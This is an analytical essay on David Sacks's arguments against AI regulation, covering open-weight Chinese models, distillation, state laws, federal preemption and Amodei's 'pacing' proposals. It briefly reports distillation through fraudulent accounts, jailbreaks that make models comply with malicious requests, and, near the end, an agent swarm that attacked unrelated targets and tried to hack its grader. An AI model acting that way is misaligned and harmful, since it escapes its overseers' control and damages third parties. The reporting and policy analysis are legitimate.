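*c* + *v*.

If *c* is $2 and *v* is $3, the limit is $5. If a law or a legal risk makes the open model a dollar more expensive to use, the limit rises to $6, while the closed provider's own costs stay the same. This is the mechanism Salop and Scheffman described, in a form unusually favourable to the incumbent. If the open model disappears, only other closed providers restrain the price.

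Customers do seem to switch. AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that the three most used models in October 2026 on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, were Chinese. Developers there can change models easily, so they probably care more about price than most customers do. But established companies use Chinese models too. Airbnb's customer service agent runs on Alibaba's Qwen, and DoorDash sends some internal tasks to Kimi.

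This restraint on prices is weakest at the frontier, where *v* is large. A bank that needs the best available model to find flaws in its software has little reason to choose a cheaper one that misses them. Closed providers also compete with each other, so OpenAI could not charge whatever it liked even if Kimi vanished. Sacks's claim is more convincing for the large volume of ordinary work that a slightly older model can do.

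His argument about power does not depend on price. Unlike a customer of Claude or ChatGPT, a company with its own copy of a model can keep using it if the developer raises prices, changes the terms or closes. Openness protects users because the developer cannot control their copies, which is also why safety advocates object to it.

### The July 2026 dispute

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights on the 27th. *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (Axios, 2026) reported that the model beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in blind tests of front-end coding (building what a website's visitors see). Kimi K3 also outranked Anthropic's Opus 4.8 in a broader text ranking and cost roughly 40% less. Sacks called the result "concerning" and blamed American policy, including a push for federal agencies to approve models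 before release.

Some of Trump's officials drew a different conclusion. Fortune (2026) reported that the administration was considering a ban on Chinese open models, partly to prevent a crippling cyberattack. Nearly 200 startups asked Trump not to cut off access to the models they build on. During this debate, Sacks said on the *All-In* podcast that treating Chinese open models as tainted by stolen intellectual property would "put a dagger through the heart of the entire American open source ecosystem". He added that Anthropic "doesn't want to have the competition".

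The laboratories' positions differed from what Sacks had suggested. On 24 July Nvidia published the letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which compares open weights to the open-source software that now supports most of the internet. OpenAI and Google signed it, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had already told Fortune that he did not support a ban. Axios's *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reported that Anthropic was the only frontier laboratory that declined to sign.

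Posts by Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, gave Sacks better evidence. Ball expected that the government, instead of banning Chinese models, would create "large amounts of regulatory risk" for their users by having agencies issue informal guidance that spread fear and doubt. Newcomer, a publication about venture capital, asked whether Ball was predicting this or hoping for it. Sacks denounced the idea. Such uncertainty would raise *c* without a vote in Congress and hurt small companies most, because they have the fewest lawyers.

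### Cursor and Thinking Machines

Sacks cites Cursor and Thinking Machines, a startup led by the former OpenAI executive Mira Murati, as proof that a Chinese model stops being Chinese once an American company trains it further.

Sacks is right about Cursor, whose *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) names Kimi K2.5 as the base model. But Moonshot said, in a post that Willison (2026) reproduced, that Cursor used Kimi through the American host Fireworks AI "as part of an authorized commercial partnership", rather than just as a free download. Cursor did not mention Kimi when it launched Composer 2, and a co-founder later called the omission "a miss", according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech*. SpaceX has since bought the company behind Cursor, so it is no longer the independent startup that the example suggests.

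The Thinking Machines example is mostly wrong. Thinking Machines trained its model, Inkling, from scratch on 45 trillion tokens. Kimi K2.5's role was limited to generating data used in the first round of fine-tuning, according to *Thinking Machine Lab's Inkling Model Targets Trust and Flexibility in Open-Source AI* (Weijin Research, 2026).

The correction helps Sacks's argument. If learning from Claude's answers taints Kimi, Inkling may be tainted too, because it learned from Kimi's. Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, calls Thinking Machines' models the best open weights built in the United States, so a strict rule against tainted models could cover the leading American alternative to the Chinese ones. In August Sacks found an example that fits his description better. Benzinga (2026) reported that the legal technology startup Harvey had trained Kimi K3 on legal data to make its Tenet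 model, which did very well on legal tests at a fraction of the usual cost.

"The entire American open source ecosystem" is still an exaggeration. Nvidia, Meta and Reflection AI also publish open models, and a rule about Kimi would not necessarily affect them. It would hurt companies that adapt other developers' models for specialised uses, a large and growing business but only part of open-source AI.

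### What distillation is, and whether it is theft

The alleged copying is called distillation. A developer sends a stronger model many questions, records the answers, and trains its own model to give similar ones, all without seeing the stronger model's weights. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The dispute is about distilling a competitor's model when the competitor forbids it.

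In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed 3.4 million of these to Moonshot. In April Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused China of taking American laboratories' intellectual property on an "industrial scale". In July Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the government could sanction companies found guilty of this.

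If each of Moonshot's exchanges with Claude contained 3,000 tokens, the total would be about 10 billion tokens, or 0.03% of the 30 trillion it trained Kimi K2.5 on. That is too little to account for most of Kimi's knowledge. But a strong model's worked solutions to hard problems are far more useful per token than ordinary web pages, and developers use them late in training, when a small amount of data can change a model's behaviour a lot. We therefore cannot tell from the number of exchanges how much worse Kimi would have been without them.

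According to *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition*, Sacks argues that taking a company's model weights would be theft of software, but that learning from the model's outputs, known as distillation, is different. He says OpenAI and Anthropic apply an inconsistent standard when they complain about distillation, because they have defended training on other people's published work. He also says a company worried about distillation should improve its safeguards and enforce its terms of service.

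The first argument is fairly strong. A customer who breaks Anthropic's terms has broken a contract, but that doesn't obviously make the resulting model stolen goods. An American startup that later downloads the model never agreed to that contract. The second argument is good as a charge of hypocrisy, but reading a public web page does not require thousands of false accounts or a way around a ban on customers in China.

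Anthropic has begun taking the steps proposed in the third argument. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the company stopped users from editing Claude's earlier reasoning in a conversation, which is one way to extract that reasoning, and separated its older models from its newer ones. Technical defences alone may not be enough, because a distiller's questions can look like an ordinary programmer's. By mid-October the government had not put any company on its trade blacklist for distillation.

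### The proposal to make companies disclose Chinese models

Three people told Reuters that by November 2026 the Treasury and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy had considered a milder measure, which would require American companies that use Chinese AI models to say so on their websites. The aim was to discourage such use without new restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing. It was unclear whether the idea was gaining support or would become a formal rule.

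John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House select committee on China, welcomed it. He said that risks remain even when a company runs a Chinese model on its own infrastructure. Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, who chairs the House Homeland Security Committee, had already written to Airbnb, DoorDash and Cursor's parent company as part of an investigation into their use of Chinese AI. The Chinese Embassy objected to politicising technology. Airbnb took no position in its statement, but said that its AI ran "overwhelmingly on US-origin models" and that American providers hosted the few Chinese ones it used.

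Moolenaar has a point about infrastructure. Sacks observes that no data goes back to China, which answers the fear of spying, but a model can still have weaknesses wherever it runs. The Manhattan Institute cites tests in which several Chinese models wrote less secure code depending on who the user was, and a customer of a coding tool might reasonably want to know that.

A notice on a website costs almost nothing to write, so the fixed-cost argument doesn't apply here. The damage would come from lost customers, which is the purpose of the plan. The rule would also need to define a Chinese model. Thomson Reuters, which owns Reuters, says it "substantially retrained" the version of Qwen it uses. Composer 2 has had extensive further training, and Inkling learned from Kimi but contains none of its weights. A broad definition would cover all three, while a narrow one would reward companies for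 retraining a model just enough to avoid the notice.

This is the closest the government has come to the labelling Sacks attacked in July, and the pressure for it came from people worried about China. Kratsios, who runs the White House office involved, co-chairs the president's science council with Sacks. Amodei had written four months earlier that American businesses' use of Chinese open models was "certainly irrelevant" to his main fear.

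### How far open models trail

The danger from open models depends partly on how soon they match the best closed ones. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that open models were about three months behind on average. The results that Thinking Machines published with Inkling in July 2026 show that the gap varies by task. The table covers six open models, including Inkling but not Kimi K3, and three closed ones.

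| Test | Best open-weight model | Best closed model |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2026) | 99.2% | 99.9% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 91.1% | 94.1% |
| Work at a computer's command line (Terminal-Bench 2.1) | 82.7% | 89.5% |
| Hard programming tasks (SWE-bench Pro) | 62.1% | 80.0% |
| Expert questions without tools (Humanity's Last Exam) | 40.1% | 53.3% |
| Short factual questions (SimpleQA Verified) | 57.0% | 77.3% |

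Open models had almost caught up with closed models on the tests that nearly every strong model passes, but were well behind on hard programming and factual knowledge. Within days, Kimi K3 beat the leading closed models at one kind of programming. "A few months behind" is a reasonable summary, but it averages very different abilities, and the lag in hacking or biology may differ from the lag in mathematics.

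### How much danger they add

The relevant comparison is between a world with a particular open model, such as Kimi, and the same world without it. A criminal who lacks Kimi may still have an older open model, a stolen account with a closed provider, or a trick for getting past the provider's safeguards.

OpenAI attempted this comparison before it released its gpt-oss models in August 2025. Its researchers trained a version to stop refusing requests and to be as good as they could make it at biology and hacking. It still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below its "high" risk level, though it may have slightly extended what open models could do in biology. OpenAI had an interest in this result, but the method is the right one because it measures what an attacker would have after removing the safeguards. The result is not reassuring about later models.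 If open models trail the most capable ones by some months, they will eventually reach the level of Mythos, the Anthropic model that Sacks compared to a cyber weapon.

Refusal tests are limited evidence about the safety of open-weight models, because they measure a model as its developer shipped it, and someone with the weights can retrain it. In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for American models. The Thinking Machines results show that openness does not explain all of that gap. On a test of refusing dangerous requests about weapons and violence, the open-weight Inkling scored 78.0%, above Google's closed Gemini 3.1 Pro at 65.2%, while DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 36.0%. Claude Fable 5 scored highest,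 at 96.0%, but it scored only 55.1% on harmless requests that resembled dangerous ones, where most of the others scored above 90%.

On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop. The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to other models, probably closed ones. The agency said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not new in kind, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

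The industry letter says that broad access helps defenders. This is plausible for software, because a company can use the same model as an attacker to find and fix its own flaws. In a reply that Anthropic published on 27 July, Amodei says he thinks broad access is at least as likely to help attackers, and gives biology as his example. A capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while producing and distributing a vaccine would take years. If he is right, open models should not be judged by their average effect, because one such attack could outweigh the benefits of a great deal of cheap software. An open developer who discovered that a model could help in this way would be unable to withdraw it, as a closed provider could.

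### Existing exemptions and Anthropic's position

The EU's AI Act makes some allowance for open models. A developer that publishes a model's weights under a free and open licence does not have to prepare certain technical documents for regulators and for companies that build on the model. It must still have a copyright policy and summarise its training data. The exemption does not cover models that pose a "systemic risk", so the largest open models do not qualify.

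President Biden's export rule of January 2025 controlled the weights of the most powerful closed models but did not cover published weights. Trump's administration rescinded it that May. Export law does little to restrict published weights in any case. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that controls can still work, but only if they target the right chokepoints.

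SB 53 has no general exemption for open weights, and it probably doesn't need one. A developer of open models can publish the required safety framework and model report before release. The law's security duties concern unreleased weights, and it does not require a shutdown switch. Sacks's objection that safety law cannot accommodate open models therefore applies much more to SB 1047, at least before its amendments, than to SB 53, which California enacted.

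Amodei wrote in July that Anthropic "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". Like Sacks, he opposed a ban on Chinese models. He wrote that it would protect American AI companies from competition but do little to stop terrorists and criminals, who are unlikely to be the legitimate American businesses it would bind. He asked instead for tighter controls on chips, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

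Each of these measures would still help Anthropic commercially. Fewer chips and less distillation would weaken the Chinese developers who offer the cheapest alternatives to Claude. The tests matter most because the same rule can affect developers unequally. A closed developer whose model contains the knowledge to make a pathogen might pass by showing that its filters block requests for it. An open developer cannot rely on filters, so it would have to show that the model lacks the knowledge or that nobody can cheaply restore it. This would put open models at a disadvantage, but it reflects a real difference in risk. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) also noted that closed laboratories stand to benefit from closer scrutiny of open ones.

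Most small developers would be spared testing, since Amodei supports exempting less capable models such as those from startups and universities. The larger weakness in his plan is that, as he concedes, testing would have to be global to be effective, and even the Chinese Communist Party would need to take part. He thinks it might, because biological weapons threaten China as well. Until it does, a testing law could stop Thinking Machines from publishing a dangerous model but could not stop Moonshot, whose model Americans could download.

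The Manhattan Institute has suggested a compromise. Leading laboratories want antitrust protection so they can cooperate against distillation and other security threats. They would get it if they promised to publish capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, once each had passed an independent risk evaluation. Startups could then plan around American releases instead of starting with Qwen or DeepSeek. The proposal would not settle what to do about a model that failed the evaluation, especially if a Chinese developer had already published one just as capable.

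## State laws, federal preemption and the race with China

Congress has not passed a safety law for frontier models, so the American rules that Sacks objects to have mostly come from the states. He argues that separate rules from fifty states will overload startups with paperwork and help China catch up. While he was czar, the administration tried to override the state rules in several ways. By the end of November 2026, Congress had not agreed to preempt them, and the administration's efforts had not led a court to rule against any of them.

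### What a patchwork costs

The patchwork argument multiplies the fixed costs that already weigh most on small firms. Suppose a startup sells software that screens job applicants in ten states, and each state requires a yearly audit that costs $50,000. If every state insists on its own audit, the startup pays $500,000. If one audit satisfies all ten, it pays $50,000. In general, if *Fᵢ* is the cost of complying with state *i* alone, the total cost *C* lies between the most expensive single rule and the sum of them all:

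max(*F*₁, …, *Fₙ*) ≤ *C* ≤ *F*₁ + … + *Fₙ*.

For a startup with $5 million in revenue, that range is 1% to 10% of revenue. The upper limit holds unless two states impose contradictory requirements, which would force the company to build two versions of its product or leave one of the states.

So the number of states with a law matters less than whether a developer can satisfy them all with the same work. The frontier safety laws are fairly compatible in this respect. California gives a developer 15 days to report most critical safety incidents and New York gives it 72 hours. A developer that reports within 72 hours therefore meets both deadlines, though it has to file twice. SB 53 also allows California to accept a federal incident-reporting standard in place of its own if the federal one is at least as strict.

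### Bills, laws and frontier laws

The White House said in December 2025 that state legislatures had introduced more than 1,000 AI bills. Most bills never become law, and many of those that do have nothing to do with safety testing. The table gives successively narrower counts for 2025, using figures from the White House, the National Conference of State Legislatures and the Future of Privacy Forum, which do not all define an AI bill the same way.

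| What is counted | Number in 2025 |
|---|---|
| AI bills introduced | More than 1,000 |
| AI measures that states adopted | About 100 |
| Bills passed that affect how private companies build or use AI | 20 |
| Frontier safety laws | 2 (California and New York) |

Even the count of a hundred adopted measures overstates the burden, because it includes a North Dakota law against using AI-powered robots to stalk people and Montana's "Right to Compute" act, which restricts government regulation of computing.

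However, Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told the Associated Press that legislators introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025, and that Republicans wrote some of them (*Trump tried to block state AI regulations*, ABC News, 2026). The same story reports that after governors vetoed or derailed several broad bills, legislators turned to narrower ones, such as limits on how chatbots may talk to children.

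Illinois legislators also passed a frontier safety bill almost unanimously, and in mid-June it was awaiting Governor JB Pritzker's decision. It resembles the California and New York laws but would also require an independent auditor to check whether developers follow their own safety policies. California had dropped an audit requirement nine months earlier. This supports a fear Sacks's allies often express, that a light law in one state becomes the starting point for a heavier one in the next. But the burden would still fall on developers of the largest models, and a startup with a hiring tool would not need an auditor.

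Colorado's 2024 AI Act is a much better example for Sacks. It imposed duties to disclose, report and prevent discrimination on companies that built or used AI systems for decisions such as mortgage lending, student admissions and hiring. Its main small-business exemption applied only to companies with fewer than 50 employees that used these systems, so a three-person startup that built one did not qualify. If ten states had passed different versions of that law, the startup could have ended up near the top of the cost range.

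Colorado's original AI act never took effect. The legislature first delayed it, and in May 2026 Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement based mainly on notices to consumers, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) complained that the new version removed "many important safety and testing requirements".

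Colorado passed its act more than a year before Anthropic endorsed SB 53, which is another reason to doubt that the company drove the "state regulatory frenzy". The patchwork that could really hurt startups consists mainly of rules on how AI is used, and Anthropic's warnings about catastrophe had little to do with those rules.

### From Biden's order to the moratorium

In his first week, Trump revoked Biden's 2023 order, which had required developers to tell the government about any training run above 10²⁶ FLOP and to share the results of their safety tests. This left frontier developers without a federal reporting duty. California later used the same threshold for SB 53, so the states were partly replacing the federal requirements he had revoked.

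Sacks, Michael Kratsios and Marco Rubio, then acting national security adviser, signed the AI Action Plan in July 2025, six months after Trump ordered it. The plan directed agencies that fund AI projects to consider a state's regulatory climate and to limit funding where the state's rules might make the money less effective. It also called on the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to examine whether state AI rules interfered with its work. Under the plan, states could still pass "prudent laws that are not unduly restrictive to innovation". The plan included research on how AI models work and federal evaluation of frontier models for national security risks, which made it less dismissive of danger than Sacks was in his interviews.

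While Sacks was helping to write it, Congress considered a much blunter measure. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed Trump's budget bill by one vote, with a clause that would have barred states from enforcing most laws on AI models and automated decisions for ten years. The White House supported the moratorium, arguing that a patchwork of state laws would "sow chaos and slow innovation", according to eWeek's *Anthropic Feud With the White House Exposes Deep Divide on AI Oversight* (2025). Congress wrote the clause, so Sacks had no formal role and could only argue for it.

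In the Senate, Ted Cruz of Texas tied the moratorium to federal broadband money, because the special procedure for budget bills excludes measures with no real effect on the budget. He then agreed with Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee to shorten the moratorium to five years and exempt some laws on child safety and on the use of people's voices and likenesses. Blackburn abandoned the deal within about a day and moved to strike the whole clause, which the Senate did on 1 July by 99 votes to 1.

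The moratorium had more support than the vote suggests. Even Cruz voted to remove it once the deal had collapsed, and Thom Tillis of North Carolina was the only senator who did not. Still, its supporters could not find a majority, and they failed again that autumn when they tried to attach preemption to the annual defence bill.

Quartz's *Tensions are brewing between Anthropic and the White House over AI regulation* reported that Amodei had called the moratorium "too blunt" and had objected that it did not replace state rules with federal ones.

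### The December 2025 order

Trump then acted without Congress, signing the order on 11 December 2025 with Cruz and Sacks beside him. The order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), gives Sacks's office a consulting or drafting role in nearly every part. The table lists each measure and its known results.

| Lever | How it is supposed to work | Result |
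|---|---|---|
| Litigation task force | The Justice Department challenges state laws in court | It backed xAI against Colorado and Minnesota; no ruling on the merits in either case |
| List of "onerous" laws | The Commerce Department names laws for the task force and for funding cuts | Due 11 March 2026; not out by late April |
| Broadband money | States on the list lose part of their federal broadband grants | Notice not out by late September |
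| Other grants | Agencies may ask states not to enforce their AI laws while they receive money | No sign by June that the White House had withheld any |
| FCC standard | The FCC considers a federal disclosure rule that would preempt state ones | Cannot start until Commerce publishes its list |
| FTC statement | The Federal Trade Commission explains when consumer law overrides state AI laws | Proposed on 1 July, almost four months late |
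| Recommendation to Congress | Sacks and Kratsios draft a national framework | Published 20 March |

The agencies missed all three of the deadlines that fell on 11 March, about two weeks before Sacks stepped down, according to Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026). Axios also reported that the White House was calling legislators in Republican states to get AI bills changed. These calls may have had more effect than the formal measures, but they leave few records to check.

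The order's powers against state laws are weak because only a statute, or a regulation that Congress has authorised an agency to make, can preempt them. Broadband Breakfast reports that Alan Butler, who runs EPIC, wrote four days after the signing that the president "does not have the authority to 'eliminate' state laws". The order therefore depends on finding existing federal law that state rules already violate.

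One possible argument is the dormant commerce clause, a doctrine that forbids states from discriminating against commerce from other states or burdening it excessively, even when Congress has not legislated. The order's claim that states "impermissibly regulate beyond State borders" relies on it. But in 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, although almost all of the pork sold there came from farms in other states. A law that applies equally to all AI developers who offer models in California, whatever state they are based in, looks rather similar. As LawAI points out, the order also lets the task force use any other legal argument it can find.

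So far it has used others. The attorney general set up the task force in January 2026, and on 24 April the Justice Department (2026) moved to join a lawsuit that Musk's xAI had brought against Colorado's act. It argued that the act violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection, because the act required companies to prevent unintended differences in outcomes between groups but let them discriminate to promote diversity. Polis signed the replacement law three weeks later, before any court had ruled. The lawsuit may have sped up the replacement, but legislators had been trying to rewrite the act long before xAI sued.

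*DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the department supported xAI again in August. Minnesota had banned AI tools that turn pictures of people into realistic nude images, with penalties of $500,000 per violation, and xAI argued that the ban violated free speech. On 4 September a federal judge refused to block the law. xAI had sued nearly three months after the law was signed, which suggested that it faced no urgent harm, and the judge thought the public interest tipped "steeply" towards the state. The judge did not discuss whether xAI was likely to win in the end, and xAI appealed, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* (2026).

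Neither case tests Sacks's claim about startups, because the equal protection and free speech arguments would be no stronger or weaker if only one state had an AI law. The Minnesota case also seems to conflict with the White House's assurance, reported in the AP story, that it would not target state laws protecting consumers and children.

The FTC (2026) also used Colorado as its example. In a proposed statement, which the commissioners approved for public comment by 2 votes to 0, it argues that a company deceives consumers if it secretly distorts a model's answers for ideological ends. A state law that requires such distortion would therefore conflict with the federal ban on deceptive practices and be "impliedly preempted". Sequeira (2026), in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, noted that Colorado had already repealed the rules at the centre of the proposal. EFF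 (2026), a digital rights group, told the commission that it could not preempt laws Congress had left alone, and that making it the judge of which AI outputs are accurate would violate the First Amendment. Even if the FTC's theory is sound, it would not apply to SB 53, which does not dictate how a model answers.

Broadband money is the order's strongest means of pressure on states, but the money has been delayed for states regardless of their AI laws. The order concerns "non-deployment" funds, which are what remains after a state has paid to build its networks. Roll Call's *Senators press administration for answers on broadband funds* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department has repeatedly missed its own deadlines for explaining how states may spend up to $21 billion of this money. The department said it needed more time to review comments on how states might use the funds, so the AI condition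 may not be causing the delay. But Republican senators from Maine and Louisiana were among those asking for the guidance in September, and a threat that delays money for every state is hard to maintain.

### Preempt first or legislate first

After Sacks attacked Anthropic in October 2025, Jack Clark asked whether Sacks had "published an approach for what federal regulation of AI could look ...", eWeek reported. Sacks did so in March 2026 with a White House framework, released six days before he stepped down. In it, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard" that would override conflicting state laws. Axios called the four-page document more a list of priorities than a plan.

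The December order had already indicated that the administration wanted a national standard to protect children, copyright, communities and free expression. It did not list catastrophic risk, the subject of SB 53 and the RAISE Act. Safety advocates and Anthropic rightly object that frontier developers would have had no safety duties if Congress had followed that list and overridden the state laws.

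Sacks has a democratic argument for federal preemption, since a company in Texas that sells software nationwide must follow California's rules, though nobody in Texas voted for the legislators who wrote them. A pathogen would also cross state lines, so catastrophic risk is a natural subject for federal law. Anthropic agrees that one national standard would be best. Clark said the company turned to California because the federal government had failed to "get its act together".

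Sacks and his critics disagree mainly about whether Congress should preempt state AI laws before it passes federal rules, which affects who has bargaining power. While state laws stand, companies that dislike them have a reason to accept federal rules in exchange for preemption. If Congress preempts the states first, those companies can oppose every federal bill that follows. The failed moratorium would have given them ten years to do so.

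A June 2026 draft bill by Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Democratic colleague in the House, combined duties on catastrophic risk with a three-year bar on state laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Prominent members of both parties attacked it. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) also quoted a safety group that thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

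The FRONTIER Act, which followed in July, would preempt less state law. States could not place new obligations on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting. They could still make rules for companies that use AI, protect minors and decide what their own agencies buy. This is nearly the opposite of what would help startups, because the bill would displace the state laws that hardly affect them and keep many of those that do, such as rules on hiring software and children's chatbots.

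Trahan went further on 19 November and called for "floor preemption", under which a state could keep any law more protective than the federal one. That would suit California but do little for Sacks, because companies that sell nationwide would still have to meet the strictest state's standard. A federal ceiling would give companies uniform rules, but if Congress set it too low, no state could correct the mistake. Trahan's fellow Democrats will have more influence over this choice from January 2027, when they will control both chambers, but Smith (2026) writes in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* that the midterms "won't end America's AI patchwork".

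### How large the American lead is

Sacks thinks the United States must get AI regulation right because China is so close behind. In June 2025 he estimated the gap at three to six months. The White House later explained that he meant AI models and that Chinese chips were one to two years behind, according to TrendForce's *China Just 3-6 Months Behind US in AI Models*. In January 2026 he warned that Americans could lose the race through too much "pessimism" about AI. On 8 June 2026 he told Larry Kudlow that the United States was only six to nine months ahead, Fox Business reported.

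Taken literally, his two estimates mean that the lead grew during a year in which SB 53 took effect and states introduced a record number of AI bills. The estimates are a politician's round numbers, so they are weak evidence, but they don't support the idea that state laws were already eroding the United States' lead.

Researchers usually measure a lead in time. They take the best score *s* that a Chinese model has reached on some test and find out how much earlier an American model reached it:

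lead = *t*(China reaches *s*) − *t*(US reaches *s*).

Epoch AI estimated in early 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a gap that ranged from four to fourteen months. Sacks's figure of six to nine months is therefore a fair summary of the period before he spoke. A month after he spoke, the Chinese model Kimi K3 was ahead of the American models at one skill, front-end coding. Epoch's estimate covers only models that outsiders can test, so a laboratory that keeps its best model private makes its country look further behind than it is.

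A single number cannot capture all the differences between the United States and China in AI. Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026) argues that the two countries have different goals, with American companies leading in large models and software that acts on users' behalf, and China leading in physical AI, such as robots. Someone concerned with manufacturing might say that the United States is already behind, and changing SB 53 would not alter that.

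### Whether safety rules would lose the race

If American and Chinese developers would otherwise advance at the same speed, and a safety law slows the Americans by a fraction *s*, the American lead shrinks by *s* months every month. A lead of *L* months therefore lasts *L*/*s* months.

| Slowdown from the law | A six-month lead lasts | A nine-month lead lasts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 100 years | 150 years |
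| 5% | 10 years | 15 years |
| 20% | 2.5 years | 3.75 years |

The first row is probably closest to the proposals for disclosure and audits. A compliance bill of $5 million is 0.5% of a billion-dollar research budget, and the leading laboratories spend far more than a billion. The share of spending is only a rough guide to the slowdown, because the people who test models for dangerous abilities are scarce and might otherwise be improving the models. But even a 5% slowdown, ten times that share, would take a decade to use up a six-month lead, and many other things would decide the race before then.

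In June 2025 Sacks himself named talent, innovation, power generation and chips among the building blocks of AI, MeriTalk reported. A duty to publish a safety framework takes away none of these. Chips matter much more to the race with China than such a duty does, and the administration has been willing to make concessions on them. Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chips to China three days before he signed the order against state laws. Sacks had defended chip sales by arguing that they keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology and deprive Chinese chipmakers of customers. That could be right, but Brookings thinks Chinese policymakers have every incentive to build a fully self-reliant supply chain anyway. If they do, the sales help China now and create little dependence later.

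China also regulates its developers. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to register their algorithms and, for services that could influence public opinion, pass a security assessment. Officials mainly look for forbidden political content, so the rules don't offer a way to test whether an AI can help build a weapon. But Chinese companies have stayed within months of the frontier while completing more paperwork before release than any American state requires.

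Sacks's argument about China is stronger against state rules on the *use* of AI than against frontier laws. If ten different hiring and lending laws made American businesses slow to adopt AI, the country could have the best models and still benefit less from AI than China does. That is a reason for Congress to make these rules consistent, but the FRONTIER Act would mostly not do so.

A rule that delayed the release of every new model by three months would cut a six-month lead in released models to three months. Unlike a slower pace of development, the delay would not shrink the lead further each year, because developers could work on the next model while they waited. Chinese companies that learn from American models would also have to wait for them.

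## Approval regimes, coordinated slowdowns and product liability

A disclosure law would barely slow American developers, but since September 2026 Amodei has argued that they need to slow down. He wants outside evaluators working within the companies, tests that can stop a model, a mandatory wait before one model helps build the next, and government support for coordination between competitors. Sacks replied that the leading companies can slow down whenever they like, and that product liability already gives them a reason to be careful.

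Sacks's economic objections are stronger against approval regimes than against SB 53, because an official who can block a model has the kind of power the Civil Aeronautics Board had over airlines. But his alternative has to account for disasters that no company could pay for.

### What Amodei proposed

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for "pacing", his term for deliberately slowing the growth of the most advanced models' capabilities. First, he wrote, AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because AI systems were doing more of the work of building their successors (recursive self-improvement). The second reason was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked targets unrelated to its task and tried to hack the program that was grading it.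 The damage was small, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers.

He thought the 2023 proposals for a pause had made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling powerful ones. He argued that an extra year or two of safety work could now greatly reduce the risk.

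Amodei's plan had three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access to check its safety practices and report incidents. Second, companies in democracies would agree on common standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the evaluators at once. Coordination between companies was harder because Amodei thought it would need an antitrust waiver (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*).

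On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) turned the plan into five principles for a federal law. The table lists them beside Anthropic's own steps, mostly as described in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (Parekh, 2026).

| Principle | What the law would require | What Anthropic does now |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | A report whenever a frontier model starts training or internal use | Publishes risk reports |
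| Testing and auditing | Tests by government or licensed outsiders, who could block release or internal training | Has paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve |
| Embedded evaluators | Outsiders with access like an employee's | Has begun working with them |
| Speed limit | A wait of 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to improve the next one | Waits 14 days |
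| Pacing | No training or deployment beyond set levels of capability without matching gains in safety | Has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks |

The rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. Amodei describes Anthropic's own steps as experiments, not permanent commitments. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports him saying that Anthropic delayed training for six weeks mainly to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, not because of a security incident.

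### What Sacks answered

Sacks answered the September essay on 13 September. He wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI are the frontier, so the easiest way to avoid building superintelligence "is for you to agree not to build it". Constantin reported that Sacks also told them to stop pretending that antitrust law had to be suspended "so you can form a cartel". Talking Points Memo's *AI Frontier Labs and the Loving Hand of Product Liability* quotes his other main demand: "Stop pretending you need a regulatory approval process that supersedes product liability."

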